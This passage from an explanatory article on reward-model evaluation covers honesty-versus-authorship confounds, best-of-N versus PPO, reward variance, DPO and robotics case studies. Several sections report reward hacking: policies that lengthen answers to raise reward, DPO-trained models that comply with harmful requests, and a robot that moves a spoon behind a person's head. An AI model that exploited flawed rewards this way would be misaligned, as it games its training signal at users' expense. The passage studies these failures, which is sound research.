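| 100% | 52% | 49% | It relied on something that the new pairs don't contain |

The scores in the example fit the second pattern. A team that tested only same-author pairs would see 96% and might wrongly conclude that authorship didn't matter. In the fourth pattern, the cause is probably an accidental feature of the original files, such as a stray space after every response from model B. The team should compare how it prepared the old and new data before drawing any conclusion about honesty.

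Even the first pattern doesn't show that the model rewards honesty, because it may reward criticism instead. The team therefore also needs prompts that present excellent work, where the honest response is praise and the dishonest one invents faults. A model that scores 97% with the authors swapped but 5% on these prompts has learned to reward criticism. If it scores well on both, the team can say that it distinguishes honest assessments from dishonest ones in either author's style, at least for requests like these.

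## Whether the score predicts how the trained model behaves

Developers want a language model that writes better answers, and ranking pairs correctly is only a step towards that. The answers the language model writes during training may look quite different from the responses in the held-out pairs, so a reward model can score 100% on those pairs and still give high scores to bad answers.

### How optimisation leaves the test pairs behind

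The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the language model. Reinforcement learning updates the model with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes its high-scoring responses more probable. The updated model then writes new responses.

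Both procedures select for high scores, which favours responses the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Ordinary test pairs may contain few overrated responses.

Reinforcement learning can turn a response that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts into its usual answer. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely, so the same response would reach the user at most 1.6% of the time when N is 16.

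The two-feature reward model from earlier puts a weight of 3 on the cue and 0.5 on the intended criterion, and it ranks every held-out pair correctly. Suppose the two features vary independently among a language model's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 responses by this score is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean on the cue, but only 0.29 on the criterion. Choosing by the criterion alone would raise that 0.29 to 1.77, so the reward model misses about five sixths of the possible improvement.

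### Accuracy and best-of-N sampling

Accuracy predicts best-of-N results fairly well. Malik and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they selected.

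Factuality scores correlated most strongly with these results, while Focus and Ties scores correlated less. Malik and colleagues suggest that the seven tests don't measure the skills Focus and Ties require. Focus may also correlate less because style partly predicts its labels, and a reward model that scores well by relying on style would gain little from it when choosing between solutions to a maths problem.

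Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link under more controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. One model at a time played the part of the true human preference, the "golden" reward, and the other nine were its imperfect proxies. This gave 90 combinations. To measure how much an imperfect proxy costs, they compared two policies that started from the same model $\pi_0$:

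$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average golden reward, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised against the golden reward. If optimising against the proxy raises the average golden reward by 1.5 points and optimising against the golden reward raises it by 2, the ratio is 0.75.

Accuracy on RewardBench pairs correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to understate the best-of-N result, but accuracy still leaves 43% of the variation in the ratio unexplained for best-of-N and 59% for PPO.

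The experiment provides little evidence about trivial separability. All ten reward models learned from the same responses and differed only in random label noise. If those responses contained a cue, the golden model could have learned it too, and a policy that exploited the cue would have looked successful.

One of their comparisons does bear on easy pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench's easy Chat section predicted the results on its own prompts less well than accuracy on Chat Hard did:

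| Accuracy measured on | Correlation with results on Chat prompts, best-of-N | Correlation with results on Chat prompts, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.50 |

These correlations have margins of error of roughly 0.06 to 0.1, so the true gap could be smaller. A gap still makes sense, because when most models pass a section easily, the small remaining differences between them may be mostly noise.

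How well the score predicts behaviour also depends on which responses are in the test pairs. Wen and colleagues got the best predictions for PPO by pairing high-quality responses with middling ones, while pairing middling responses with poor ones worked better for best-of-N. PPO pushes the policy towards the top of the reward range, so the reward model has to tell good responses from very good ones. A test set whose rejected responses are all terrible doesn't measure that ability.

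Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a proxy's errors were purely random. They assume that the proxy reward is the golden reward plus independent noise, $r = r^* + z$, and that both follow a bell curve. Then a fixed share of any gain in the proxy reward is real:

$$\frac{\sigma_{r}^2}{\sigma_{r}^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the golden reward and $\sigma$ is that of the noise. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a share of 35%, and 90% accuracy to a share of 90%. At 100% accuracy there is no noise and the whole gain is real.

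Their experiments didn't always follow this curve. With one golden model, the golden reward hardly declined however hard they optimised the proxies, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, even at similar accuracy. A cue is one way to break the assumption of independent noise. The two-feature model is 100% accurate on pairs like those in training, yet only a sixth of the possible gain is real, because its errors appear only when the cue doesn't match the criterion.

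### What changes with reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues found a much looser relationship between reward model score and policy performance with PPO. They trained the same Tülu policy separately with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but most with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the 60.3 average of a DPO model trained on the same preference data.

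The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from Llama Instruct instead of the Tülu model, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Some of the benchmark's highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a good reward model's recipe to one's own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

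A cue is probably not the main explanation here, because benchmark scores still predicted how well reward models chose among 16 responses from the same Tülu policy. The predictions failed only when training changed what the policy wrote.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, compared the two uses on a smaller scale. Their test pairs measure whether a response meets one particular user's wishes. They used six reward models to improve a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and a larger model judged how well the results met each user's criteria:

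| Reward model | Accuracy on test pairs | Score, best of 16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

All six reward models improved on the original policy with best-of-16, but two of them made it worse with PPO. Ma and colleagues had switched off the penalty for drifting from the original policy, so nothing limited how far PPO could move the policy to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

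The least accurate reward model came second in both columns. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues call the link strong because two older personalised benchmarks did worse. But with six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these figures are compatible with no relationship. They measured each model's accuracy precisely, on about 2,800 pairs, but this doesn't make up for having only six models.

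This finding is also about accuracy in general. Classifiers that used only style ranked at most 65% of these pairs correctly, so no simple style cue can explain most of the labels.

Another comparison gives more direct evidence about superficial cues. Lai and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, the two generative reward models with nearly equal accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on tests of science, coding and instruction following. With RRM-32B, whose correct verdicts more often had unsound explanations, the policy's performance collapsed. This is consistent with RRM-32B relying more on superficial features, although the two reward models could differ in many other ways.

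In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, the cue is easier to identify because a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses. Response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The larger reward model also gave the best style-adjusted results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, and about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition. A higher RewardBench score alone didn't reliably lead to a better ArenaHard score.

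Accuracy also treats every mistake as equally serious. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors do no harm in reinforcement learning, and a few help. For example, misranking two bad responses that the policy almost never writes should matter little. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm usually correlated better with the trained model's performance than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

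### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still work poorly for training if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy generates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves this for policy gradient methods, which include PPO.

These methods adjust the policy according to how far each sampled response scores above or below the average. If a policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, the gradient with respect to the first response's logit (the number that sets its probability) is 0.2. If the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same but the gradient is only 0.005.

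Multiplying all the rewards by 40 would fix this example. It won't help if the reward model gives much higher or lower scores to responses that the policy rarely writes, because multiplying would make those scores extreme. Even after developers normalize the whole range, the scores of the probable responses may still be close together.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance, the variance of the scores of on-policy responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

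$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

A thousandfold drop in variance makes this lower bound ten times as long. The proof has to show that low variance keeps the higher derivatives small as well as the gradient, because otherwise a gradient that starts small could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets nearly every ranking wrong can be fast if it gives one good response a very high reward.

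They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five trained reward models had learned from different mixtures of on-policy pairs and pairs from UltraFeedback. For a sixth, they compressed the true reward so that it kept every ranking but separated the responses less. The table shows three of the trained models and the two perfect ones:

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
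|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on on-policy pairs only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, optimizing one trained reward model raised the true reward faster than optimizing the true reward directly. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The six reward models compared include the compressed reward, which is perfectly accurate but has low variance by design, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with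 a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more with longer training, because gains from an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and may reverse.

Best-of-N depends only on which response the reward model ranks first, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, whatever its reward variance. This may be one reason accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

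In this theory, accuracy is perfect across all responses the policy could write, so the slow learning isn't caused by a cue. But reliance on a cue can also cause low reward variance. In the honesty example, the original pairs had a margin of 8, mostly from authorship. If the team uses that reward model to train model A, the candid and flattering answers are both in A's style and score only 1.5 points apart. If half the answers are candid, the variance is about 0.6, whereas it would be 16 if honesty alone had produced the 8-point margin. Judging by the held-out margins, the team would greatly overestimate how effectively the reward model can train A to be honest.

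Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No single reward model was best for all of them. The lowest-scoring reward model gave the highest variance and the largest gain in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policies.

### DPO models that rank better and write worse

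DPO has no separate reward model to choose, but the question about accuracy remains. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy using the policy's own probabilities, not its implicit rewards. Many finished models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Random guessing would score 50% on pairs but less on UltraFeedback, where a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order. Still, a model can evidently be a usable chatbot without giving preferred responses the higher probability.

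Chen and colleagues then followed Pythia-2.8B through DPO training on human preferences from HH-RLHF. At intervals, they measured its win rate by having GPT-4 compare 500 of its responses with a baseline's. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy continued to rise but the win rate fell. Test loss was still falling at that stage, so a developer who watched only the loss would have had no reason to stop training.

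In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's part of the DPO loss by a constant between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the reference model had more influence. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability a model acquires in pretraining.

These were noisy human preferences, so the reversal doesn't require a trivially separable dataset, but such a dataset could make it more likely because it has no contrary pairs to stop the margins from growing. The safety experiments in *More is Less* fit this prediction, since the DPO loss fell almost to zero on GPT-4o's answers and the trained models complied with many harmful requests.

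Implicit rewards also generalise less well than ordinary ones. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model on the same data, using Gemma and Mistral models of two and seven billion parameters. The two were about equal on held-out pairs from the same dataset, where the ordinary reward model was ahead in 52% of experiments, but it was ahead in more than 90% on other datasets. Across five kinds of change in the data, the implicit reward lost 3% more accuracy on average and 7% at most. The gap appeared whether the prompts or the responses changed. A likely reason is that implicit rewards depend more on the specific words in a response, as Razin and colleagues found when they compared the two kinds of reward model.

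This matters when developers use a DPO model to label new data. In iterative DPO, the policy writes fresh responses, a reward model ranks them, and training continues on the new pairs. Lin and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2B and measured the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

| Stage | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| After DPO | 10.1% | 10.1% |
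| First round of new pairs | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| Second round | 13.9% | 11.1% |

Both versions improved, but the one trained with the ordinary reward model improved more, a difference that held-out accuracy would not have predicted. The final gap was 2.7 points, which is less than twice the standard error expected for a benchmark of this size, so it may be partly chance.

### Robots that learned the wrong reward

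The clearest cases of high accuracy with a wrong reward come from robotics, where researchers can program the true reward and check what the robot does. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 preferences between recordings of simulated robots. To get recordings of varying quality, they added different amounts of noise to the movements of an expert policy. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

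| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward scored the failed policies higher than the successful ones. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the reward as intended, and the failures came from the reward.

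In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher reward to a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The two measures agree while the spoon is in front of the face. Once the spoon is behind it, the signed difference becomes negative and the learned reward keeps rising, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

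The robot in the reaching task folded its arm and spun. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speed, from the reward model's inputs drastically improved the robot's behaviour. Test accuracy was a poor guide to such problems. Some reward models with more than 99% accuracy still produced bad policies, and in some experiments higher validation accuracy was associated with worse behaviour.

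These results are directly relevant to trivial separability because the reward models ranked held-out recordings almost perfectly using features that failed elsewhere. Language models may fail less dramatically, since they start out producing fluent text and training usually penalizes them for drifting away from it.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built a perfect cue on purpose. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same colour in training. They then swapped the colours. The table shows accuracy for reward models trained in the ordinary way on one task, either from a list of measurements (including each cube's size and colour) or from camera images:

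| Task | Measurements, original colours | Measurements, swapped | Images, original colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

Five of these reward models scored 100% with the original colours. After the swap, their accuracy ranged from 5.3% to 98.7%. The cue was equally reliable in training for all five, so a model trained on a trivially separable dataset doesn't necessarily depend on the cue, and a perfect score doesn't show whether it does. Colour may be easier than size to extract from an image. The image experiments also used fewer pairs and longer recordings, so the type of input may not explain the whole difference.

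Their remedy, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the method splits the representation $\phi$ of each recording into a part that points in that direction and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training makes the first part account for the preference and discourages the remainder from doing so. Hwang and colleagues trained on all four tasks together from images, then tested on the pulling task with swapped colours. Accuracy was 58.7% with the ordinary loss and 98.0% with the stricter version of ReCouPLe. In a similar test based on measurements, robots trained with ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often after the colour swap.

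Hwang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 across reward models between accuracy outside the training distribution and the success of the resulting policy. The figure comes from a separate experiment without a colour swap, in which reward models trained on three tasks were tested on a fourth. Average validation accuracy on the training tasks was between 78% and 81% for all four training methods, while accuracy on the new task ranged from 55% to 66%. Four methods are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but accuracy on the new task was a better basis for choosing between them than validation accuracy on the training tasks.
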